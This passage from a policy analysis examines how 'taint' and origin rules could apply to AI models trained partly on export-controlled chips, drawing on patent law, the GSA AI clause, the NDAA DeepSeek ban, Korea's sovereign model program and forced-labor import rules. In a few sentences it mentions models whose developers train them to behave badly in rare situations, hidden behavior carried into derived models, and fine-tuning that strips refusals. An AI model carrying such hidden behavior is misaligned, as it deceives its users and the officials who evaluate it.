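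The commission often required deletion for several years but may now be abandoning it. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, name General Motors, Weight Watchers and Amazon among the companies whose settlements involved deleting data or algorithms. In March 2026 the commission settled with the dating service OkCupid without requiring any deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard such remedies as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out.

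Some models trained on OkCupid data were deleted anyway. In 2014 OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition developer. After the settlement, Clarifai deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them, and certified this to the commission on 7 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The deletion came twelve years after OkCupid shared the photos and could not undo whatever customers had already done with the models.

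### Buyers who did not know

How far a restriction reaches under these laws also depends on what people know. According to Ropes & Gray, an importer under section 271(g) owes nothing for sales made before it had notice of the infringement. Notice can be a detailed written accusation, or information that would persuade a reasonable person that infringement was likely. This protection excludes companies that carried out the process, knew that the maker was using it, or own or control the maker. One court let a jury decide whether a chip buyer "controlled" the large, unrelated factory that supplied it.

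English copyright law similarly required Getty to show that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that its model was an infringing copy.

A taint rule could treat a developer and an app maker differently based on what each can find out. A developer who trains a model further can reasonably ask where the weights came from. A shopkeeper with a chatbot on her website cannot find out, and it would be unfair to penalise her for using it before officials publish its status. But a knowledge requirement rewards people for not asking, so the rule would need to specify which buyers must inquire.

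### Three products of the hypothetical model

Suppose a government treats the hypothetical model as tainted when it leaves country C, because controlled chips did 3 of its 10 units of training. Three products follow:

- a legal assistant, which the developer makes in country D with 0.01 units of fine-tuning on uncontrolled chips;
- a second model, which another company trains from random weights with 5 units on uncontrolled chips, using answers bought from the first model's developer;
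- a phone app that sends its users' questions to the first model and displays the replies.

The table applies each law's wording to them, on the assumption that information can count as a product. Training on controlled chips takes the place of the patented process, the photographs or the unlawful data. In the third column, which adapts the copyright rule, the test is whether a product contains the tainted weights, not whether it contains the chips.

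| Product | Material change | Contains the chips | Contains the tainted weights | Developed "in whole or in part" with the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal assistant | Tainted | Untainted | Tainted | Tainted |
| Second model | Probably untainted | Untainted | Untainted | Probably tainted |
| Phone app | Untainted | Untainted | Untainted | Probably untainted |

**The legal assistant** is the easiest case. Fine-tuning barely changed its weights, and the base model could already answer legal questions, so the change is closer to turning a chemical into a salt than to turning compound 6 into cefaclor. Section 734.9(l) would also have kept a fine-tuned model under export controls.

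Under the Senate report, even a minor change can be material if it affects an important feature of the product. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which is an important feature. The developer could then argue that the altered model was a new product and free of the restriction, even though it would be more dangerous than the original. A taint rule should therefore not exempt an altered model solely because the change is important.

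The second model is the most difficult. It contains none of the first model's weights, and training turned a collection of answers into a working model with a completely different structure and use. Under the reasoning in *Eli Lilly*, that should be enough to break the connection. *Genentech* supports the opposite conclusion, because the connection held there even though the hormone did not contain the plasmid. Under the viability test, the second model is untainted if the company could have obtained equally good training data elsewhere, for example by hiring people to write the answers at a reasonable price.

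Whether a deletion order covers the second company's model depends partly on the order's wording. Everalbum's order covered models developed "using" the data, and a lawyer could argue that the second company used only the first model's answers. Cambridge Analytica's order covered anything that "originated" in part from the data, which more naturally includes models derived from it indirectly.

Tracing does not settle the question either, because the result depends on how much earlier work officials count. Suppose the answers took 0.1 units to generate, also on uncontrolled chips. If officials count only that work and the new training, the controlled share is zero. If they add the first model's whole history, the share is 3 out of 15.1 units, or about 20%. The European Commission leaves a parent model's training out of its count, while the AI Diffusion Rule would sometimes have included it.

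If the history is included, a hundred companies that bought the developer's answers would each have to count all 3 units of controlled training, even though the developer did that training only once. People also post AI models' answers on public websites, and later developers collect those answers as training data. Without a minimum amount, one popular tainted model could taint nearly every model that came after it. Stopping at the weights avoids both problems, but it lets a company obtain many of a tainted model's abilities by buying enough of its answers. A reasonable compromise would count only private data that a developer deliberately obtained from a tainted model in large amounts.

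**The phone app** contains no weights, since the model stays on a server. Its users receive text, which is information under *Bayer*. The deletion orders could still apply to the app if its programmers used the tainted model to write its code, because the app's own algorithms might then count as developed in part with controlled chips. That would be absurd for an app that displays replies, and the same reasoning could cover almost any modern program.

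An app that stores a quantized copy of the model on the phone does contain the weights, so the second patent exit would depend on what the model does in the app. If the app gives legal advice, the model is essential and the restriction would cover the app. If a note-taking app uses the model only to suggest titles, the model might count as trivial and nonessential. But anyone could extract the weights from the note-taking app and use them for something else, so this exit works less well for models than for car parts. A rule could instead restrict only the copy of the weights, not the rest of the app.

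A restriction that covers only the weights also gives companies a reason to keep models on servers abroad and sell access to them. A government that objects to the use of a tainted model, rather than its transfer, would have to regulate access separately.

### Barring goods made with AI

The widest proposal extends a restriction beyond software to ordinary goods. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, suggests an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or individual models. A country would qualify if its oversight of AI met international standards. Participating governments would ban imports of "goods whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions, and a country might have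 to adopt both measures to be certified.

The proposal borrows from the bodies that set international standards for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering. If a country oversees aviation poorly, the United States can bar its airlines from adding US flights, which gives its government a strong incentive to improve. An import ban would create similar pressure, since most countries care more about access to large markets than about AI standards. It would also cover a dangerous model trained without supervision on uncontrolled hardware, which a rule about chips misses.

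The ban depends on where the AI comes from, so it needs an origin rule. Suppose countries A, C and D are certified and B is not. The hypothetical model's developer used B only to generate synthetic data and run its experiments. Officials would have to decide whether that work makes the model a product of an uncertified jurisdiction, and each test of origin discussed so far could give a different answer.

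They would then have to follow the model into goods. If the factory that makes the $110 office chair used the model to plan its deliveries, the model has arguably become part of the chair's supply chain, though the chair is the same as it would be if the deliveries had been planned with a spreadsheet. The iron ore and the car raised the same problem, which patent law solved by letting the connection lapse. Without a similar limit, the ban would eventually cover most manufactured goods from any country whose factories used uncertified AI. It would amount to a general trade embargo, which governments would hesitate to impose on an important supplier.

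Enforcement would be harder than for the circuit boards that the Montreal Protocol's members decided in 1993 not to police. A customs laboratory cannot detect whether an engineer consulted a model. Officials would have to rely on declarations from exporters, many of whom would not know which models their suppliers used.

The ban could also conflict with trade law, although one precedent suggests that certifying countries might be defensible. The United States used to bar shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that such a measure could serve a legitimate conservation purpose, but ruled that the United States had applied it in an arbitrary and discriminatory way, partly because it expected other countries to adopt essentially the American programme. The United States then began to accept programmes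 of comparable effectiveness, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised measure in 2001. A ban on goods made with AI would need a different legal exception, and its defenders would have to explain what threat the chair poses.

Another objection is that a furniture exporter in a poor country could unfairly lose its market because its government had no AI regulator, even if nobody there had ever trained a large model. Certifying such countries automatically would help, as long as large developers could not then move there to escape supervision.

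Most of these difficulties come from the word "goods". A ban limited to model weights, access to models, and products that contain weights would keep much of the pressure on countries with AI industries and spare the furniture exporter. It would put less pressure on a country that exports cars and steel but not AI, and the proposal's broad wording makes most sense as a threat against such a country.

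## Rules that already give AI models a nationality

A ban on AI from uncertified countries would need a way to assign each model to a country. Several public buyers and funders already do this, because they want to spend money on domestic models or keep foreign ones out of their systems. Their rules use three kinds of test: who the developer is and who controls it, where development took place, and whether any weights came from an earlier foreign model.

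### "American AI Systems"

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that much of the US government uses to buy goods and services. In March 2026 it published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a draft clause for contracts involving AI. The clause would have required contractors to use only "American AI Systems", defined as systems "developed and produced in the United States". It would also have prohibited foreign AI systems, including AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

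The definition depended on where the work took place, and the ban on components depended on who did the work or controlled the result. A model could fail either test. Google, for example, develops its Gemini models partly in London, so a strict official could have excluded them even though Google is an American company. The draft did not specify how much of the work had to take place in the United States, or whether design, pretraining or fine-tuning mattered most.

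Wiley pointed out in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* that the Trade Agreements Act is less restrictive of foreign products than GSA's March draft of the AI terms. France is a designated country under the Act, so Talend's database software could compete for federal contracts, but the draft would have excluded a French AI model.

The law firm Baker Botts argued in *GSA's New AI Clause* that the line between American and foreign AI might be impossible to draw. It wrote that a typical system might combine a model from an American company, training data labeled in Kenya, open-source components from laboratories around the world, and chips designed in California but made in Taiwan.

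The chips are the weakest part of this objection. If a training chip were an "AI component", nearly every leading American model would have counted as foreign, because a Taiwanese company fabricates most advanced AI chips. GSA is very unlikely to have meant that, since no part of a training chip ends up in a model. Even if it did, the draft's test would have depended on who made the chip, not on whether anyone restricted its use.

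The objection about open-source components was stronger. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the ban extended to open-source data and research from abroad. Few developers could claim to have avoided such material. After widespread criticism, GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and postponed the clause.

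### From a ban to a test of control

GSA published a new draft on June 17. As Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains, it replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of large language models that met certain criteria. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe three parts:

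- A company incorporated in the United States and subject to American law develops, manages and operates the model.
- No foreign government can compel disclosure of government data, or of operational details that could compromise the model. Entities under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government may not develop or operate its core components.
- Incidental foreign components, such as open-source code and published research, are acceptable if they bring no security risk or foreign control.

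The test no longer depended on where a model was developed. An American company could meet the first criterion with a model it trained in Norway, but a Norwegian company could not meet it by training one in Texas.

GSA showed its reasons for the change when it asked the public whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign owners who might covertly change a model and so affect government data or decisions. Someone who controls a model can do that wherever its developer trained it. This concern gives no reason to count training chips toward a model's nationality, since a chip's maker normally has no control over the finished weights.

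The new wording was easier to satisfy but less definite. "Maximize" sets no minimum, so a contractor could not tell how much more it had to pay for an American model before a foreign one became acceptable. The word "incidental" caused more trouble. In August the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government contractors, pointed out in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that many open-source models include work by developers in several countries. It asked whether a foreign contribution would disqualify a model maintained by an American organization, and proposed that such a contribution should not by itself count as foreign control.

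Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia raised similar objections to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This principle works well for leaks, because the original developer receives no government data when a contractor runs downloaded weights on its own secure server. But it does not deal with a model whose developer trained it to behave badly in rare situations, because that behavior is in the weights the contractor downloads.

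### The clause now in force

GSA issued a final version at the end of September, and it took effect on October 19, 2026. The agency used a class deviation, a procedure that let it apply the clause before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a rulemaking with another round of public comment is still to come. Until then, contracting officers can put the clause in new contracts and, at their discretion, in existing ones.

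The final clause still contains requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. A main contractor must normally pass such terms to subcontractors that handle government data. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes an exception for two new categories: open-source components and the "fully open model", whose architecture, parameters, code and datasets are all available for public inspection.

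The exception does not cover "open-weight models", whose developers publish the parameters but not the corresponding training code and data. This excludes most of the well-known open models, including those of DeepSeek and Alibaba. Few developers publish their training data, though the American institute Ai2 does so for its OLMo models.

The exception concerns only what a main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. The contractor remains responsible for the clause and must use its best efforts to vet them. Still, the distinction makes sense if officials worry about hidden behavior, since outsiders can look for its causes in published data and code. They would learn less about hardware, because the definition of a fully open model does not include records of the chips. A developer could publish everything on the list without saying where it trained the model or on what hardware.

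### DeepSeek and its successors

Congress based its test for military purchases mainly on named companies and countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* reports that Section 1532 of the act bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring "covered" AI, including systems from DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer. The ban also applies to AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that contractors may not use these tools either, though the Secretary of Defense can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as scientific research.

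The legal definition depends on companies and their owners. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* lists developers that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, as well as companies domiciled in a covered nation or subject to that nation's unmitigated ownership, control or influence. A version of the wording in the document database ETO AGORA also covers any developer in which High Flyer directly or indirectly owns at least 20%. Under that wording, if High Flyer bought 20% of a start-up in Singapore, the start-up's models would be covered even if its engineers had trained them from random weights and used no Chinese technology.

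The same wording comes close to addressing derived models. It covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by" DeepSeek, which is most naturally read to mean that DeepSeek must have developed the successor too. It covers R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, and would also cover a future DeepSeek model with another name.

In early 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama models from the American company Meta on R1's answers. Under this reading, DeepSeek developed the resulting models, so they are covered, though most of the training compute was Meta's. Soon afterwards the American company Perplexity trained R1 further to remove Chinese censorship and released it as R1 1776. Under the same reading, Perplexity developed that model, though nearly everything in it came from DeepSeek.

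Perplexity could argue that the ban doesn't cover R1 1776, its fine-tuned version of DeepSeek's R1, because R1 1776 is not a successor "developed by" DeepSeek. The Pentagon could reply that anyone who runs R1 1776 is still running DeepSeek's weights. The Pentagon has the better case, since a light fine-tune would otherwise be enough to get around the ban. Congress could have prevented the argument by adding the words "or derived from". A careful contractor will treat both R1 and R1 1776 as covered.

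### South Korea's "from scratch" requirement

South Korea applies a stricter test of ancestry in its sovereign foundation model program. Teams must design and pretrain their own models, so a fine-tuned foreign model does not qualify. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI. It planned to drop the weakest at regular intervals and wanted models with at least 95% of the performance of the best foreign ones.

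This definition seemed less clear once people examined the first results. In early January 2026 the head of another Korean AI company alleged that Upstage had derived its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage opened its training records to outsiders, and the accuser apologised. Critics also noticed that parts of SK Telecom's code and design resembled DeepSeek's.

The accusation against Naver was harder to answer. The weights of its model's vision encoder, which converts images into numbers a language model can work with, were almost identical to those in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Naver acknowledged adopting an outside encoder, but said it had done so deliberately for compatibility and efficiency and had encoder technology of its own. It also said it had developed the core of the model, which it compared to a brain, entirely by itself.

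The ministry announced its decision on January 15. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user reviews for 25. Naver's total was among the top four, but the ministry excluded it for failing the independence requirement. Officials explained that teams could use open-source technology, but that an independent model had at least to be trained from freshly initialised weights. NC AI lost its place because of its scores. Both companies accepted the result, and neither applied for the extra place that the ministry then opened, which went to the start-up Motif Technologies.

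SK Telecom stayed in the program, which helps clarify the ministry's distinction. A team could borrow a published design, because it would still have to train the weights, but it could not borrow weights for even one component.

Naver would probably have passed a percentage test, because an image encoder usually accounts for a small part of a large model's weights and training compute. The ministry in effect set the limit for foreign weights at zero. American patent law offers some support for this, since the encoder is not a "trivial and nonessential component" of a model that needs it to understand images.

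Naver's reply still has some merit. If the program was meant to ensure that Korean companies could build every part themselves, evidence that Naver could make its own encoder should have counted in its favor. Alibaba also could not withdraw an encoder that Naver had already downloaded. The ministry's answer is easier to defend as a rule for awarding support than as a rule for trade. A company that fails it loses a subsidy but can still sell its model, and a simple rule saves officials from judging how important each borrowed part is.

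The ministry excluded Naver over a downloaded encoder, but it did not demand independence in hardware. The government's support for the teams included the use of Nvidia chips, which South Korea cannot make. Chips are arguably a greater source of dependence than a downloaded encoder, because a foreign supplier can stop selling them or its government can forbid the sale.

### European or Canadian weights only

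A French research project uses a similar rule on a much smaller scale. It analyses geological maps and other technical documents, some from companies in the nuclear fuel cycle. European export controls can restrict sending these documents to servers outside Europe. *Marginal utility as a resource-allocation rule for sovereign document AI* (Gans Combe, 2026) sets out two separate criteria for choosing models.

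The first, on control, requires the weights to have a permissive licence and the model to run on a single accelerator on European infrastructure that the project's operator controls. The second, on provenance, admits only models of European or Canadian origin, "including by lineage", so the project excludes a model if the weights of any component came from an organisation elsewhere. Software libraries and published architectures may come from anywhere.

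The table shows how four of the models fared.

| Model | Publisher | Control | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral AI, France | Passes | Passes |
| Idefics2-8B | Hugging Face | Passes | Fails |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Google DeepMind | Passes | Fails |
| Llama 3.x | Meta | Fails | Fails |

The project disqualified Idefics2 because its vision encoder, SigLIP, comes from Google. SigLIP has about 400 million parameters, around 5% of the model's weights. The language component is Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, which the project allows. The project had already used Idefics2 in experiments and now has to move to a family of models with a European lineage.

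Gans Combe separates control from provenance, which GSA's March draft did not do. Gemma 4 meets the control criterion because the project can run it privately, but it fails on provenance because an American company trained it. Control matters more to users who mainly want to keep their documents secret, and provenance to those who distrust the developer or want to support a local industry.

Neither criterion covers the hardware used for training, and the limit of one accelerator applies to running the model. Mistral could have trained its weights on any chips without affecting the result.

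A lineage rule of this kind also covers only the weights. If a European company trained a new model from random weights on millions of answers from an American one, the new model would contain no foreign weights. It would probably qualify under the project's wording and under the Korean requirement as the ministry explained it. Neither resolves the problem of the second model in the previous section, which learned from a tainted model's answers.

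### Derived models in American products

It is easy to lose track of a model's ancestry once companies build products on open weights. On November 20, 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published the results of an investigation into Chinese models in American products. The committees examined the models' origin, data and training, as well as how companies obtain them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They requested documents and briefings from the delivery service DoorDash, the rental platform Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

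The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The chairmen compared this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove, though radios on towers are easier to find than renamed models.

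In March 2026 Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, released a programming model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users discovered the connection from a model identifier. Anysphere then confirmed it, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake. Lee Robinson, an employee, wrote that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model, and Anysphere's own training for the rest.

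On these figures, Anysphere used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the European threshold of one-third, so EU guidelines would normally treat Anysphere as the provider of the new model. If a taint rule applied to the base's training but not to Anysphere's, the tainted share of compute would be about 25%, the limit used in earlier examples. But the Korean requirement would exclude Composer 2 however much training Anysphere added, because the model's weights did not start from random values.

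Under GSA's June draft, Anysphere's product might or might not have counted as American. Anysphere is an American company and controls the product. However, Kimi is the core of the product's model, so it is difficult to call Kimi an incidental component, and officials would have had to decide whether Moonshot, Kimi's developer, was under the influence of the Chinese government.

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent used 13 models and relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he praised as good, fast and cheap. Because the agent has no single origin, a nationality rule would have to apply to each model or limit how much of the agent's work a foreign model may do.

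The committees' strongest argument for looking at ancestry is that a derived model may carry the original's training and behavior into a new product. They also warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. It is plausible that a light fine-tune retains the original's behavior, but this is less certain for Composer 2, whose later training used more compute than its base model's training. However, a stage's share of compute doesn't reliably show which behaviors survive or which stage supplied a model's abilities.

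The report also finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers used fraudulent accounts to collect large numbers of those models' answers. If the source of those answers counted toward a model's origin, some of these Chinese models would be partly American. The committees treat them as Chinese because of who developed them and who can influence those developers.

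One group of the report's recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". Disclosure would be a milder remedy than a ban, and Cursor could have done it in one sentence saying that Composer 2 is based on Kimi K2.5. The developer of a merged model would have to list more models. Naming the base model would help customers judge the risk of hidden behavior, but it would not reveal which chips Cursor or Kimi's developer had used.

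### The hypothetical model's nationality

Suppose one company, incorporated in country A, developed the hypothetical model from random weights, renting computers in B, C and D for the later stages. Suppose also that country A adopts the Korean "from scratch" requirement and the criteria in GSA's June draft, with itself in place of the United States. The table compares the results with the model's compute share, including synthetic data. It also shows two variants in which the company does all the work in A.

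| Version | June criteria | "From scratch" | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Original | Probably domestic | Domestic | 30% |
| All stages in A, on controlled chips | Domestic | Domestic | 100% |
| All stages in A, on uncontrolled chips, with a foreign vision encoder | Probably domestic | Not domestic | 0% |

The original version probably meets the June criteria because the developer's seat is in A. This is not certain because copies of the weights were in C during reinforcement learning. Officials might have objected if C's government could have forced the data center to hand over details that made the model less secure. They would have had the same worry about uncontrolled chips in the same building.

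The March draft is harder to apply. The company did 30% of the counted training in B and C, so a strict official could deny that it "developed and produced" the model in A. Customs might choose A or C under the approach it has used for software.

In the second version, every operation ran on controlled chips, yet the model is still entirely domestic. Moving the work to A even removed the doubts about foreign governments. In the third version, no controlled chips were used (assuming the encoder's developer used none either), but the model fails the Korean rule. A government that used nationality to identify tainted models would therefore clear the second version and could reject the third.

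Nationality rules would be a poor substitute for a taint rule, but some of their procedures could help administer one. GSA's June draft required contractors to disclose every language model they used, normally within 120 days of starting work. A government could add a line for training hardware to the same form. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement has objected that companies that only install or use another developer's model do not know its internal workings or where its training data came from. They are even less likely to know which chips it was trained on, so the developer would have to supply that information, with some evidence.

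## Proving what a model was trained on

Customs officers rarely visit the factory that made a product, so they decide its origin mostly from documents. The traditional document is a certificate of origin, which a chamber of commerce or government office issues after looking at the exporter's evidence. Newer trade agreements often let traders certify origin themselves. Under USMCA, the importer, exporter or producer can do this on an invoice, and one certification can cover identical shipments for up to a year. To certify a car, a carmaker can rely on a supplier's declaration, such as a gearbox maker's statement of where the gearbox originates.

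An importer who claims a lower duty must already hold the certification. Customs usually accepts it at first but may check it later, so USMCA requires traders to keep their records for at least five years. Officials can send the producer a questionnaire or, with its consent, visit its premises. If the producer does not answer or refuses the visit, customs can deny the lower duty, and the importer must then pay the higher one.

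The burden of proof changes when the US government seeks to penalize a false statement. For fraud, the civil penalty can reach the full domestic value of the goods, but the government must prove the fraud by clear and convincing evidence. For negligence, the government must prove only the false statement, and the importer must then show that negligence did not cause it. An importer who reports a problem before officials discover it may pay less, as McAllister, Akers and colleagues explain in *New Compliance Tools* (2026).

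Missing records hurt a trader who wants a lower duty, but they could help a developer under a taint rule if officials counted only the controlled computing they could prove. How the law treats missing evidence would therefore matter more than the design of the certificate.

### Presuming the worst

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act places the burden of proof on the importer. Since June 2022, it has presumed that forced labor went into any goods made "wholly or in part" in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, or by a company on an official list, according to USTR's *Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force Release of the 2025 Update* (2025). The law has no de minimis threshold, so even a little Xinjiang cotton in a shirt's lining triggers the presumption.

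Congress chose a presumption because the people who had the evidence would not share it. In a September letter published by the Office of Rep. Chris Smith (2026), legislators from both parties wrote that the presumption is necessary because nobody can carry out independent, trustworthy audits of labor conditions in China.

An importer can either show that its supply chain has no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company, or accept that the law applies and prove by clear and convincing evidence that nobody used forced labor. It has 30 days to respond to a detention notice if customs only suspects a connection, and 180 days to protest if customs has established one and excluded the goods. McAllister and colleagues warn that affidavits and redacted records are unlikely to satisfy officials, and that a gap in the evidence for a single supplier can undermine the importer's case against the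 presumption of forced labor. Customs also considers generic supplier certificates inadequate in high-risk industries, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026).

US customs releases few of the shipments it detains. *Navigating the Complexities of Forced Labor Laws* (Santos, Rock and colleagues, 2026) reports that customs stopped 7,423 shipments in fiscal year 2025 and denied entry to 6,156 of them, or 83%. Troutman Pepper Locke puts the share released at about 6.5%. In January 2026 the agency began counting each import transaction separately, according to CBP's *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update*. Counted that way, customs stopped 22,398 shipments in fiscal year 2025 and denied entry to 10,225, or 46%. The stopped goods are worth about $191 million under either method.

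It is less clear whether enforcement was increasing. Santos and colleagues give 11,816 stopped shipments for fiscal year 2024, which would mean a fall in 2025, but Troutman Pepper Locke reports a rise of more than 50%. The rise fits better with *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, which gives a total of 16,755 detentions between June 2022 and August 2025.

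A denial rate of 83% does not mean that forced labor went into 83% of the shipments. The average shipment was worth only about $26,000, and Santos and colleagues suggest that some importers gave up because preparing the evidence would have cost too much. The official figures also combine goods that the law turned out not to cover with goods whose importers rebutted the presumption, so they do not show how often a rebuttal has succeeded.

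### Assigning a number

The EU's carbon border levy charges importers of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other products for the greenhouse gases emitted in making them. It is a closer parallel to a rule on training chips than the forced-labor law's treatment of cotton is, because the imported steel does not contain the gases emitted in making it.

An importer can use verified emissions figures from the factory or a default value for the product and country, so missing data is never reported as zero. If the EU has set no value for that country or product, the importer uses a table for "other countries and territories", according to Eurometal's *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch*.

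The EU adds a penalty to the default emissions values. For several products, the penalty is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, according to S&P Global. If the default for a steel product were 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, an importer without data would pay for 2.2 tonnes in 2026 and 2.6 in 2028. A factory that emits 1.5 tonnes would therefore have good reason to report its emissions, but one that emits 3.0 tonnes would still save money by not reporting them.

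Producers can report actual figures for some stages and use defaults for others. But according to Eurometal's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote*, once they use a default for an ingredient, they cannot use actual figures for anything further upstream. The default already includes an assumption about upstream emissions.

Default values need to be corrected and updated. The European Commission's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026), a July regulation listed under its Norwegian title, corrected errors in the original tables. Officials had accidentally left out values for some products from Albania, Zambia and five other countries, so importers had to use the general table, where the values were as high or higher. This correction applies retroactively. The regulation also fixed the defaults for certain aluminium ingredients, which should have matched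 the country with the highest emissions. The Commission must revise the default values and mark-ups by December 2027.

### Asking what the seller knew

Under export-control law, a company's duties often depend on what it knows. A company that ships a listed chip without a required licence can face a civil penalty whatever it knew. But if the licence requirement depends on what the buyer plans to do, officials generally have to show that the seller knew about those plans.

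Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) describes a proposed rule for cloud companies in which "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness from willful blindness. BIS also tells exporters that they may not "self-blind" to avoid licence requirements.

BIS publishes lists of red flags, warning signs that should make a company ask questions. One is a customer who orders more advanced chips than a private person would plausibly need and gives only a home address. A red flag does not prove a violation, but a seller who ignores one will find it hard to claim ignorance later.

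The AI Diffusion Rule added red flag 28 for cloud companies. It applied when a provider helped to train a model covered by entry 4E091 for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside a set of trusted countries. The bureau considered this a "substantial risk" because the customer could easily send the weights somewhere that required a licence, and the provider might then have aided a violation. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the bureau told the provider to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for any required licence or tell the customer that it had to.

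Red flag 28 required the provider to ask where the weights were going before training was finished, while the provider still had some influence. But it did not require the provider to check the answer. A taint rule would also need someone to ask where the weights and data had come from. Red flag 28 no longer covers any models because entry 4E091 was removed. After the bureau abandoned the framework in 2025, it issued guidance asking chip sellers to investigate cloud companies when red flags appeared, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster*.

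### A training record for models

A developer could keep a record of each stage that counts under a rule of origin. The record would include the number of computing operations and how the developer estimated it, the type and number of chips, the dates, the data center and the company that supplied the computing. It would also include a cryptographic hash of the weights at the start of the stage and another at the end. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file.

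In the hypothetical model, the hash of the weights that arrived in country C should match the hash of the weights that left country A. If it doesn't, a stage is missing from the record. Synthetic data would not cause such a mismatch, because a dataset can enter training without changing the weights beforehand. The record would therefore also have to list datasets and the models and chips that produced them.

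A cloud provider's declaration would serve the same purpose as a gearbox maker's. The provider knows which chips it rented out and for how long, while the developer knows what they were used for, so officials need evidence from both. The provider's declaration would have to name the customer, the chips and the rental period. A statement that it "generally uses uncontrolled chips" should count for as little as a generic supplier certificate.

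American proposals contain parts of such a system. Under the Diffusion Rule, some chip buyers had to sign a one-time promise not to provide cloud access for training certain models without permission, according to AGORA. Such a promise is not evidence of what the chips were later used for. The 2024 proposal for cloud companies went further by requiring annual certifications and making the companies responsible for their foreign resellers' compliance, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. Resellers matter because a developer who rents through one may never learn whose chips it used.

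Five years of record-keeping would be too short, since developers can build on old weights indefinitely. It would be better to require records for as long as anyone sells the model or one derived from it, plus a few years for audits. Officials could compare the developer's records with the provider's invoices and job logs, and visit the data center if the figures didn't match. They would use technical methods of verifying chip use where these exist, but the law would still have to specify who loses when the results are inconclusive.

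Developers could also ask for a decision before releasing a model. Santos and colleagues describe an early American programme that lets importers validate their supply chains with customs before the goods arrive. Advance validation would be even more useful for model weights, which nobody can recall once thousands of people have downloaded them.

The United States could list AI developers known to hold controlled chips and presume that they trained their models on those chips. Its forced-labor list works in a similar way, with goods from listed companies presumed to be made with forced labor. In August 2026 it added 43 companies to the 144 already on that list, according to Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026). In October it added the Chinese biotech company BGI and two affiliates. BGI denies using forced labor, as Tang reports in *US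 bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (2026).

Such a list would need reasons that a court could review. In September 2025 the Court of International Trade set aside a separate forced-labor finding against the aluminum company Kingtom because customs had not connected its conclusion to the facts, according to Santos and colleagues.

Possession of controlled chips is also weak evidence about a particular model, because a developer may use them only to answer customers' questions. But the number of chips limits how much of the training they could have done. At the speed assumed earlier, a hundred controlled chips perform about 1.3 × 10^24 operations in a year. If a developer had no other controlled chips and trained a model within that year using as much computation as the hypothetical one, the controlled share could not exceed 13%. Officials could presume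 that the developer used every controlled chip it was known to have, without presuming that it used chips nobody had found.

### If country B's records are missing

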